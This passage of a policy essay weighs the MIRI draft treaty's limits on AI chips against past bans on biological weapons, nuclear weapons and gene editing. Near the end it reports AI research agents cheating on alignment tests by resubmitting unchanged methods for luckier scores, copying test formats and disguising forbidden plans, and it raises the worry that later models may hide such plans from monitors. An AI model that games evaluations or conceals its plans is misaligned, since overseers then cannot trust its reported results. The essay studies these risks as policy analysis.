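The draft would therefore slow chip progress as well as control how people use chips, though it is less clear how much it would slow progress. The agreement's text would let officials decide which restricted research to ban and which only to supervise, so some chip research could continue. But in their commentary, the authors describe the design of better AI chips as banned.

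Their reason is that more efficient chips make a data centre easier to hide, because they need less electricity to do the same work. Cheaper chips would also undermine the limit on unmonitored clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but if price-performance grew 1.4-fold a year, the same computing power would cost about $17,000 by 2035. Many hobbyists could then afford equipment covered by the rule, and governments would have far more owners to track.

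Scher and colleagues expect that monitoring AI chip production would have little effect on other products, because AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and specialised circuits. That may be true for finished chips, but it is less convincing for limits on research. A ban on research into better manufacturing for "AI-relevant" chips could also hold back phones and laptops, whose processors come from the same fabs. A ban on research into better AI chip designs would affect fewer other products.

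### Monitoring chips instead of slowing them

Governments could monitor how companies use their chips while letting the chips keep improving. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring might include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power use. Inspectors might also rerun part of a declared job to check that it matches the owner's description. With present methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could run existing models but not train new ones.

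The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already monitors more than 700 declared facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras. There are fewer data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly 500, but a 16-chip limit would also cover many much smaller sites.

Scher and colleagues chose monitoring over destroying existing chips or stopping production because monitored chips could stay in ordinary use. But they acknowledge that this choice shortens the "breakout time", the time a country would need to build superintelligence after deciding to break the agreement. A country with monitored data centres could expel the inspectors and start training at once. A country without chips or factories might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure, which would give other countries much longer to react.

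Remote monitoring is not ready either. Chips now in use have too many security flaws for inspectors to trust the data those chips report about themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and manufacturers would then have to produce them or modify old ones. Until then, monitoring requires people and cameras inside data centres.

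Inspectors would find it easier to detect the training of a new model than to tell what an existing one is working on. This matters if existing models can do AI research. According to a paper written in August 2025, models didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much, but AI researchers have since come to rely on them far more. If a halt came after developers had trained a model that could improve AI by itself, limits on training runs would no longer be enough, and inspectors would have to monitor everything that model did.

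Monitoring and slower chips therefore deal with different parts of the problem. Inspectors can control a data centre they know about without limiting the speed of its chips. Slower chips help with the data centres that inspectors haven't found and so can't control, mainly by keeping them larger, more expensive and more power-intensive.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium. They propose that governments locate advanced AI chips, follow shipments and keep them away from terrorists and small hostile states, without halting AI development. They rely on deterrence between major powers, in which each country holds back because its rivals could sabotage a reckless project. They argue that voluntary pauses wouldn't stop states from seeing AI as a route to military dominance. They also want countries to build more chip factories at home.

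Their plan also depends on countries knowing about the projects they want to deter. If cheaper chips and better algorithms eventually let a state build superintelligence at a small hidden site, deterrence would stop working for the same reason MIRI's thresholds would. More factories in more countries would also make chips harder to track, though a government might accept this to avoid depending on Taiwan.

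### Privacy and concentration of power

Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of their proposal. It would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's lead in AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They also concede that it might fail. A country outside the agreement, or a secret government project in a member country, could still build superintelligence, and most of the rules wouldn't restrict a new kind of AI that needed little compute. They say governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the proposal.

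The loss of privacy would depend on how many people governments had to watch. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments would keep track of where such people work and interview them about their research. The main chip companies have about a million employees, so enforcing limits on chip research in the same way could affect far more people. The authors suggest it would be cheaper to monitor the companies instead, since a few individuals could not build a fab on their own. Scher counts loss of privacy as a drawback when he ranks 28 ways of verifying limits on AI research.

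Sotala and Yampolskiy consider large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and think the public is unlikely to accept it if AI risk is the only reason for it. They cite the philosopher Mark Walker's warning that people will sabotage surveillance that intrudes too much on their privacy. As a possible remedy, they mention the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that AI systems could act as inspectors and report only violations. Governments would first have to trust those systems, which may be unrealistic in an agreement that exists because people don't know how to make AI trustworthy.

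Another objection is that officials would struggle to tell permitted research from banned research. The MIRI draft allows AI research for particular uses, such as medicine or self-driving cars, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument that no clear boundary exists between narrow AI and AGI, and that attempts to define one have failed. Limits measured in FLOP avoid this problem for training runs, but research has no such measure, so officials would have considerable discretion over which scientists could continue their work.

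The authors acknowledge that a government could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever first built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and perhaps only one to ten people would control it. This reply is strong for people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is far away or impossible would see new government powers with little danger to justify them.

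The draft would concentrate power internationally too. The United States and China could amend the agreement without the consent of the other members, who could only make suggestions. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, it could still face sanctions or, as a last resort, military force.

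## What happened when other dangerous research was banned?

No government has banned research on advanced AI or faster chips, so evidence about whether bans drive work underground has to come from other fields. The relevant questions about each earlier ban are whether people continued the research in secret, who they were, how far they got compared with researchers working openly, and whether their work was less safe.

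### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969, President Nixon ended American research on offensive biological weapons. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* links his decision to pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. An international ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbade countries to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but it allowed defensive research and set up no inspections.

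The United States gave up a working biological weapons industry. Its military had approved seven agents, and plants such as the one at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could make 650 tons of agent a month, according to Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*. The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention but broke it for about twenty years. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls its secret programme by far the largest and most sophisticated in the world. He relies mainly on interviews with scientists who worked in it, because the official documents are still classified.

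Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines. Davis estimates that it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees at its height, and that the Defence Ministry's own biological facilities employed about 15,000 more. Some of the sites were only workshops or garages. FAS's *Biopreparat* reports about forty facilities, with staff split roughly evenly between weapons and cures. Davis says civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site.

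A secret project can employ many people and still stay hidden for years. Biopreparat's workforce was about ten times the number of technical researchers at the leading AI companies, yet Soviet officials hid its purpose for about fifteen years. They guarded the programme even more closely than nuclear weapons, and most employees knew only their own part of it. They also controlled the press and foreign travel, which a company in a democracy could not do.

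It is less clear that the treaty drove this work underground, because the work had always been secret. The Soviet military began the program in 1928. By the late 1960s it was achieving so little that, according to one of its scientists, commanders considered closing it. Zilinskas credits its revival to General Yefim Smirnov, who ran it, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with access to the Soviet leadership.

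Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Communist Party's Central Committee would refuse to fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal. Between 1969 and 1971, before the convention opened for signature, the government decided to expand the programme.

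But the treaty probably made the Soviet programme more attractive and harder to find. A secret weapon is most useful against countries that have stopped preparing for it. Davis writes that after 1972, Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved experts to other jobs. Even after a deadly Soviet accident in 1979, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". This case fits Max More's warning that partial relinquishment disarms responsible people.

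KGB officers at the secret laboratories also told Soviet scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons despite the ban, and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found this crude, but they had no way to check it.

By Davis's account, the hidden programme could make hundreds of tons of agent at each of at least nine sites, and its scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. But its science followed open research. Aleksandr Baev, who helped establish the first Soviet laboratory of molecular biology and microbial genetics, recalled that a 1969 paper in *Nature* had alerted him to what was coming. American scientists then published the basic methods of genetic engineering in 1972 and 1973.

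Soviet work on biological weapons grew after the Biological Weapons Convention banned it, whereas advocates of a ban expect hidden research to be much slower than open research. The global effect is harder to judge, because without the convention the United States might have restarted its programme and other countries might have begun their own.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, and drifted over part of the city and six villages. At least 68 people died. Maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001).

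A Russian-language newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident that October. American analysts went back to satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound. They soon concluded that spores had probably leaked into the air. The Soviet government said that people had eaten infected meat.

Outsiders could not determine the cause because Sverdlovsk was closed to most foreigners. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and he was sceptical of the leak theory. An American professor living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Soviet scientists presented the meat story at meetings in the United States in 1988, and Meselson told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported that explanation.

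In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk, where local pathologists had saved autopsy samples, as Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports. The samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, and the team found that nearly all the victims it could place had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Outsiders had suspected a leak within a year of the outbreak, but it took them about thirteen years to prove it.

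Secrecy made the accident worse. The authorities gave the public a false explanation, and no outside body could make them change how they worked. They moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where scientists developed a strain of anthrax three times as lethal. According to Wampler and Blanton, the new plant could produce 300 tons of spores in 220 days.

But the programme was already dangerous before the ban. In 1937 the deputy director of a Soviet weapons institute unknowingly infected himself with plague during an experiment, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died. In the early 1970s, smallpox virus from an open-air test reached a research ship on the Aral Sea and caused a small outbreak in the ship's home port. These accidents suggest that military secrecy, rather than the ban, was the main reason the work was so unsafe.

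According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Sverdlovsk is the only well-documented accident in an illegal state weapons programme since the convention took effect, but there were almost certainly others. Legal laboratories have accidents too, so nobody can calculate how much more dangerous the hidden work was without knowing how many accidents it had.

### How outsiders found hidden biological work

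Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to the West in 1989 and exposed the wider programme to British and American officials. A joint British-American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, one of Biopreparat's senior managers, defected in 1992.

Yeltsin ordered the programme closed that year, but the Defence Ministry kept its biological institutes running and never let foreign inspectors in. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to claiming that the Soviet Union had only done defensive research. This history supports Scher's idea of offering whistleblowers rewards and asylum, since Pasechnik revealed more than years of satellite pictures had, but it also shows that a government may have to wait a long time for a whistleblower to come forward.

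Iraq ran a smaller secret programme, at first inside an ostensibly civilian organisation. Iraqi officials later said the programme had started by 1974. In the late 1980s, Iraq built a factory for anthrax and botulinum toxin quickly because it took equipment from nominally civilian plants, including vaccine plants. According to Iraqi statements, the country had 25 missiles with biological warheads ready by the end of 1990.

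Private groups have had much less success. Gwern discusses Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve gas attacks in the 1990s. Its members were interested in nuclear bombs and bacteria but made only chemical weapons, and their attempt to manufacture 1,000 rifles produced one working prototype. In biology, governments got further in secret than the terrorists Kurzweil feared.

### Nuclear weapons

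Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. About seven did by the end of that decade. The usual count today is nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed its weapons. Many people in the 1940s also expected armies to use nuclear bombs routinely, according to Gwern, but nobody has used one in war since 1945.

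The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and several countries worked on bombs in secret afterwards. South Africa, which had not signed, built six and dismantled them before joining in 1991. Iraq had signed, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, but they learned of its secret uranium enrichment only after the 1991 Gulf War. Libya gave up a hidden programme in 2003. North Korea left the treaty that year and tested a bomb in 2006.

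Only states are known to have come close to building a nuclear bomb, and most secret programmes never produced one. There is less evidence about whether secret programmes were physically less safe than open ones. They also helped weapons technology spread. A network around the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold uranium enrichment equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

Gwern explains the slow spread of nuclear weapons partly by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Once the United States had shown that a bomb was possible, other powerful countries could build one, but newcomers' bombs were crude compared with the best American and Russian designs. He concludes that it is much easier to suppress the most advanced version of a technology than one that is decades old.

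To show how little a restriction on Moore's Law would require, Gwern imagines North Korea trying to keep up a similar trend in nuclear weapons. If it started at 50 kilotons and doubled the power of its bombs every 18 months, it would match the largest bomb ever tested after about fifteen years, and would then have to build even larger ones. He considers sustaining this growth extremely demanding.

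North Korea rapidly increased the yield of its nuclear tests despite heavy sanctions. Its 2006 test yielded less than one kiloton, and most estimates for its 2017 test are above 100, which means the yield doubled at least every 20 months on average. But North Korea was repeating what the superpowers had done in the 1950s. Chipmakers cut off from foreign suppliers could also improve quickly while catching up, but would find it much harder to keep improving alone once they reached the frontier.

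The trend in bomb size is also a poor analogy for the trend in chips. The superpowers stopped building ever larger bombs mainly because accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with smaller ones. Buyers show no sign of losing interest in faster chips.

### Who would have to give something up?

The reader of Gwern's essay who rejected the nuclear comparison had a point. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five nuclear powers it recognises keep their bombs, and commits them only to negotiate towards disarmament. They have a strong interest in enforcing it because it keeps other countries from becoming their equals. A worldwide chip halt, by contrast, would also bind the leaders in chipmaking.

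This objection is stronger for some restrictions than for others. If all countries stopped making AI chips but kept the ones they had, the United States would keep its large lead in AI compute over China, much as the nuclear treaty preserved the lead of the first five powers. China would therefore have more reason than the United States to refuse or cheat. A freeze on chip designs would instead let other countries catch up with the leaders. Either way, one side would lose relative to the other, so both would join willingly only if they feared advanced AI more than falling behind.

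Nuclear powers have sometimes restrained themselves. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In 1963 the three countries agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other governments could detect them fairly easily. They then moved their tests underground, as the treaty allowed, which made testing safer for everyone else because far less radioactive fallout reached the air.

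The biological weapons convention bound the leading powers too, and one of them cheated on an enormous scale. A chip halt would also bind the leaders, so it resembles this treaty more than the nuclear one. The main difference is that a bioweapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, while a leading-edge chip fab is hard to mistake for anything else.

### Gene splicing, cloning and gene-edited babies

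In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that someone might create bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules to replace it.

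No secret violation of the pause has been discovered, and the known breaches of the official American rules that followed were fairly minor. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco admitted using a piece of carrier DNA before officials had certified it. They said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material.

Waiting was easy for these scientists because they had set the terms themselves and expected to resume soon. Soviet weapons scientists did not pause, and went on to make plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the kind of experiment that had worried Berg's group. The Soviet government had already decided to cheat and had approved this work years earlier, so the voluntary pause among open researchers neither caused it nor stopped it.

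Many countries banned human reproductive cloning soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. A few people have claimed to have cloned a baby, but nobody has produced evidence. Grace argues that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying humans, even though doing so might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement not to. But the incentive to clone people in secret is probably weak, because cloned animals often die before or soon after birth and a cloned child would take decades to grow up.

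Gene editing shows that a determined scientist can break such a taboo. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls whose embryos he had altered to resist HIV. He had worked with a small team and published tools, and a Chinese court later found that he had forged ethics documents. He ignored the safety concerns that had kept other scientists with the same skills from starting such pregnancies.

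He Jiankui's editing of human embryos was less safe than an open trial would have been. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people against HIV, and the parents could have avoided infecting their children by simpler means. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no secret embryo-editing industry followed.

This case fits Merkle's claim that the few people who ignore a ban will develop the technology. One small team was enough, and it used equipment that ordinary fertility clinics have. The restriction still prevented most of the harm, because each edited baby requires a separate procedure and other scientists continued to refuse to perform it. If a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, a ban that stopped all but one developer would be much less successful.

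### Did the virus research move abroad?

In October 2014, the American government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious. It also asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily, and exempted several projects. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review process for such work.

Critics say the pause pushed dangerous research abroad. They point to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which studied bat coronaviruses with American money passed on by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. But the grant began a few months before the pause. American officials also decided that the pause did not cover these experiments, because nobody had shown that the viruses infected people. The critics reject this reading of the rules, so the dispute is partly about what counts as making a virus more dangerous.

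The pause probably did not lead to the Wuhan project, given the timing, though it may have made foreign work relatively more attractive. The project is also weak evidence of research going underground, because the scientists published papers about it, although the public learned some details only years later, after journalists sued for documents. The pause restricted American government funding but did not make the research illegal, so a laboratory with other funding could continue.

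Moving research to another country can make it more dangerous even when the work is done openly. The Wuhan researchers, for example, handled some bat coronaviruses at the second-lowest of the four standard safety levels, which many virologists consider too low.

### Which evidence is missing?

Grace lists many other technologies that people have slowed out of caution, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that the economic pressure to develop new technology is weaker than people commonly think.

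Her list is good evidence that technologies aren't inevitable, but we can learn little about secret research from most of its entries. A company can't make money from a vaccine it must hide, and a secret power station would be useless to ordinary customers. But a government could use a secret AI system for espionage or weapons research without selling it.

If a banned technology lies unused, that does not prove the ban worked, because people can neglect valuable technologies even without a ban. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming observed how mould affects bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939. Bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

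Secret programmes that succeed may never enter the record. In 1988 a careful observer could have called the biological convention a success, apart from one disputed outbreak, which even Meselson was inclined to think had an innocent cause. Pasechnik's defection a year later overturned that judgement. Other treaties may look successful today only because nobody has defected yet. On the other hand, people easily forget technologies that were considered and dropped, because they leave historians little to write about.

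Governments also tend to ban what they can do without. The United States gave up biological weapons while keeping its nuclear arsenal, and few leaders wanted cloned babies. Companies and armies want AI very much, so past bans may make it look easier to give up than it would be.

The length of a ban also matters, because researchers have little reason to hide or emigrate if they expect to wait only a few months, but much more if they expect to wait for the rest of their careers. Some temporary pauses, such as the one on recombinant DNA, end within months. Others become permanent. For example, Germany's government suspended several nuclear power stations for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then decided to close them all. An AI pause could easily become permanent too, because nobody knows how to prove that a very capable system is safe.

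### What makes secret work likely?

The table compares the fields on the features that seem to matter most.

| Field | Can it hide in ordinary buildings? | Do governments want it? | Do outside inspectors check? | Known secret work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Some do | No | Very large, for about two decades |
| Nuclear weapons | Parts of it | Some do | Yes, in treaty members | Several state programmes |
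| Human cloning | Yes | Hardly | No | None confirmed |
| Gene-edited babies | Yes | Hardly | No | One small team |
| Leading-edge chipmaking | No | Yes | Not yet | A Chinese lithography prototype |
| Large AI training runs | Not easily | Yes | Not yet | None confirmed |
| Research on AI algorithms | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Companies already keep much of it secret |

Banned research that fits in a small facility doesn't lead to much secret work for that reason alone. A fertility clinic could attempt human cloning, but hardly anyone wants to pay for it. State demand matters more, because a government can supply money, buildings, a cover story and protection from the police. The largest hidden programmes combined state demand with equipment that also had an innocent use.

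States also want leading-edge chips, as they wanted biological weapons, but a whole fab is very hard to hide. China kept a prototype lithography machine secret for some months, but a fab needs many other tools. Restricting only chip progress would therefore probably lead to much less secret work than took place despite the Biological Weapons Convention.

AI training is closer to the biological case. A data centre could hide a forbidden training run among legal jobs, much as Biopreparat could hide weapons work among vaccine work. The building and its chips would look the same from the outside. A secret site is easiest to spot by its size, but better algorithms keep reducing how large it needs to be.

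Research on algorithms most resembles research on biological weapons. A government could put a few hundred people in an ordinary office, describe their work as medical software, and let them read all openly published research. They would still need chips to test and use their ideas, so inspectors would be more likely to detect their work than work on anthrax. But if a restriction covers research as well as chips, the people drafting it should expect some governments to hide research this way.

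Inspection is the feature that negotiators can most influence. Unlike the biological convention, the nuclear treaty has inspectors, and no hidden nuclear programme that outsiders have found was as large as the Soviet biological one. Inspection can't explain all of this difference, because enriched uranium and plutonium are also much harder to make than bacteria. Iraq's secret enrichment shows that inspectors can miss a great deal when they visit only the sites a government has declared. Inspections of suspected sites, as in MIRI's draft, could help to find undeclared work.

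Regular inspections would also help an honest government prove that it had stopped. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. He complained that the visit was superficial, and Soviet scientists kept hearing that the American programme was still running.

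## Would slower chips cripple defensive research?

Critics of slowing Moore's Law also object that even a perfectly enforced halt would slow defensive research, the work that reduces danger. Computers help people design vaccines, find holes in software, track asteroids and study AI systems. If a halt slowed the defences more than the dangers, it would leave people less safe.

Kurzweil made a general case of this kind in his reply to Joy. Besides warning about underground research, he argued that technology's benefits and risks are too entangled to keep only the benefits. Medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science. He wanted each dangerous technology to have its own "immune" response, and a society that gave up a whole field would have few people who knew how to develop one.

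His test case was the computer virus. By his estimate, the damage from viruses has stayed well below a tenth of 1% of the benefit people get from computers, although many had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through. He expected a much more intense response to anything that could kill on a large scale. But computer viruses are a favourable example for him, because a software company can send out a fix within days and users can restore lost files from a backup. A vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, and it can't help people who have already died.

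A reader of Gwern's 2012 essay applied the objection to chips. The reader wrote that humanity also faces asteroids, fast-spreading diseases and fossil fuel shortages, and that better computers help with at least the last two, because they speed up drug design and disease detection, and efficient chips save energy. Gwern agreed that slower chips would affect other existential risks but wasn't sure in which direction. Cheap computing also seemed to him to encourage bioterrorism and dangerous nanotechnology. If scientists had to work on closely supervised supercomputers, their research would slow down, but a rogue researcher would also find it harder to misuse a supercomputer than his own laptop.

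### Differential technological development

Bostrom's recommendation to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones is now usually called differential technological development. It concerns the order in which inventions arrive. Even someone who believes that people will eventually invent everything possible can want the vaccine before the engineered virus, or a way to check an AI system's aims before a system that could overpower its makers.

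The approach works best when a regulator can restrict something that the danger depends on but the defence hardly needs. Kurzweil describes an example from nanotechnology, Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", in which tiny machines would have to fetch the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server. The operators could then stop runaway copying without giving up the machines' medical uses.

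Slowing chip progress is a poor way to favour defence over attack, because a bank and a thief can use the same GPU to search the bank's software for flaws, and slower progress hinders both. Governments could instead speed up defences directly by paying for vaccine factories or safety research. But slowing chips can still help if the danger depends on hardware more than the defence does.

### A simple model

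Suppose, purely as an illustration, that dangerous capability and defensive capability both grow as powers of the available hardware, *H*:

danger ∝ *H*^*a*

defence ∝ *H*^*b*

Less hardware improves the balance when *a* is greater than *b*. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, ten times less hardware reduces danger by a factor of about 3.2 (10^0.5) and defence by a factor of about 2 (10^0.3), so the balance improves by a factor of about 1.6. If the exponents were swapped, the same cut would worsen the balance by that factor.

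Asteroids are the extreme case, because slower chips do nothing to them, so *a* is zero. But *b* is probably small too. One reader of Gwern's essay imagined using vast computing power to find a single rocket trajectory that would deflect enough asteroids to keep the Earth safe for a century. Another replied that even nearly unlimited computing couldn't do this, because astronomers don't measure asteroids' sizes and paths precisely enough, and small errors grow over time. Better telescopes would help more, as would practice at deflecting asteroids, which NASA began in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into one.

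The model compares danger and defence on the same date. For AI, it may be more useful to measure defences on the day a dangerous system arrives, since slower chips also postpone that day. On present trends, a freeze on price-performance would stretch a three-year wait to about 3.5 years. If defenders' budgets grew as fast as developers', defenders would have about 1.8 times less actual compute at the end of the longer wait than at the end of the shorter one. But six more months of better algorithms would make up the difference, because both waits end at the same level of effective compute. Defenders who work with AI models would be as well equipped as before and would have had six more months to work.

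Defenders who gain nothing from better AI algorithms, such as scientists running conventional simulations, would be short of compute. With *b* = 0.3, they would get about 16% less done each month but have 17% more months, so they would get almost as much done in total. A freeze is a clearer loss for them if it doesn't delay the danger they are working on. A new disease that evolves naturally, for example, would arrive on the same date, and defences against it would be weaker.

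### Does alignment research need stronger models?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Because the danger comes from AI itself, slower chips would affect both the danger and the research meant to prevent it. People disagree about how much alignment researchers need the newest AI systems.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay that also warns of overhangs, argues that safety researchers badly need more capable models, because developers make AI safe by trial and error. Under a pause, researchers could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4, which the essay considers fairly well aligned already. It treats the years before GPT-3 as a natural experiment, because alignment researchers then had no general-purpose AI to study and mostly worked on theory. In the essay's view, that work achieved very little and left behind some misleading ideas.

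Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey shows some of what that period produced. The proposals they found most promising included confining an AI, building one that only answers questions, and having an AI learn human values. Nobody then had a general-purpose system to test these on. That supports the essay's point about testing, but it doesn't show how much more powerful than today's models the test systems must be.

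One critic of the essay called the claim that alignment research needs larger models "suspect". Another estimated that GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of work. The essay's author answered that he expected research to get much worse, but not to return to pure theory. *We're not ready* also finds that researchers can learn a huge amount from existing models. It adds that even a modest increase in scale might produce a catastrophic model, so waiting for better systems to test on has its own risk.

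*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* goes too far in arguing that training larger models yields only one extra piece of evidence about safety, which is whether everybody is still alive. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. The company learned something specific from a stronger system that failed without killing anyone. But it learned this after the failure, which is also a reason to introduce stronger systems slowly.

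A freeze on chip progress would be milder than the training pause that the 2023 essay opposes. Alignment researchers would keep their existing models and get new ones somewhat later.

### An experiment with automated researchers

The most detailed recent evidence on how much hardware alignment research uses comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to fix ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

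Four agents first surveyed the published research on a fault. Five others, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small target model, and a separate program scored the outcome on three to five tests. The agents shared their results and started again. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

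share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve results on even a single test. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic's summary. On deception, the agents averaged 85%, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But the gains also appeared on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

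The target models had mostly 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, and each attempt took about half an hour of training on one Nvidia H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more memory. A search of 150 attempts therefore took about 75 chip-hours of training, which costs $150 at $2 an hour. The five agents cost more, at about $4 an hour each, or up to $960 in total for 48 hours. Larger sets of training data didn't improve the scores. For faults like these, *b* seems to be small, and a developer whose chips had stopped improving could still afford thousands of such searches.

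These figures leave out the cost of creating Claude Opus 4.8, which required a frontier developer's data centres. Alignment research of this kind uses little compute directly but depends on a product of the race to build more capable AI. A freeze would leave researchers with Opus 4.8 and delay its successors. They would lose more if the next automated researcher were much better at alignment, but a better one might speed up dangerous research just as much. The same arrangement of agents could search for ways to make models more powerful if tests of ability replaced the tests of safety.

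Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If this holds up, defenders may not always need a system as capable as the one they are trying to make safe. The two models were close in capability, though, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

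### Where more chips would not help

All ten faults already had public tests. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main difficulty comes earlier, in turning a vague worry about AI into a precise question and judging whether the question captures the worry. He doubted in March 2026 that AI could take over this judgement within 18 months. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. This is not strong evidence against him, because people had already done the part he considers hard when they chose the faults and built the tests.

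Research on vaguer problems can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Even if no AI agent tries to sabotage the work, the results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents catch. Developers would then release a dangerous system that they believed was safe. More chips would let the agents produce more of these results, leaving people less time to check each one.

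Agents needed supervision even in the simpler study. A second check of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in some it had copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, though future models may not.

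So alignment researchers need time as well as compute. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that this is true even if AI systems do nearly all the work, since what they achieve still depends on how long they have. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists too little time and too little investment among the ways automation could fail.

A serious counterargument is that *b* may rise. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. They expect some harder faults to appear only after an AI agent has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see a rare fault. They also expect alignment to fall behind capability, because developers get quicker feedback on whether a model has become more capable. If *b* does rise, scarce chips would hurt defenders more than the present figures suggest.

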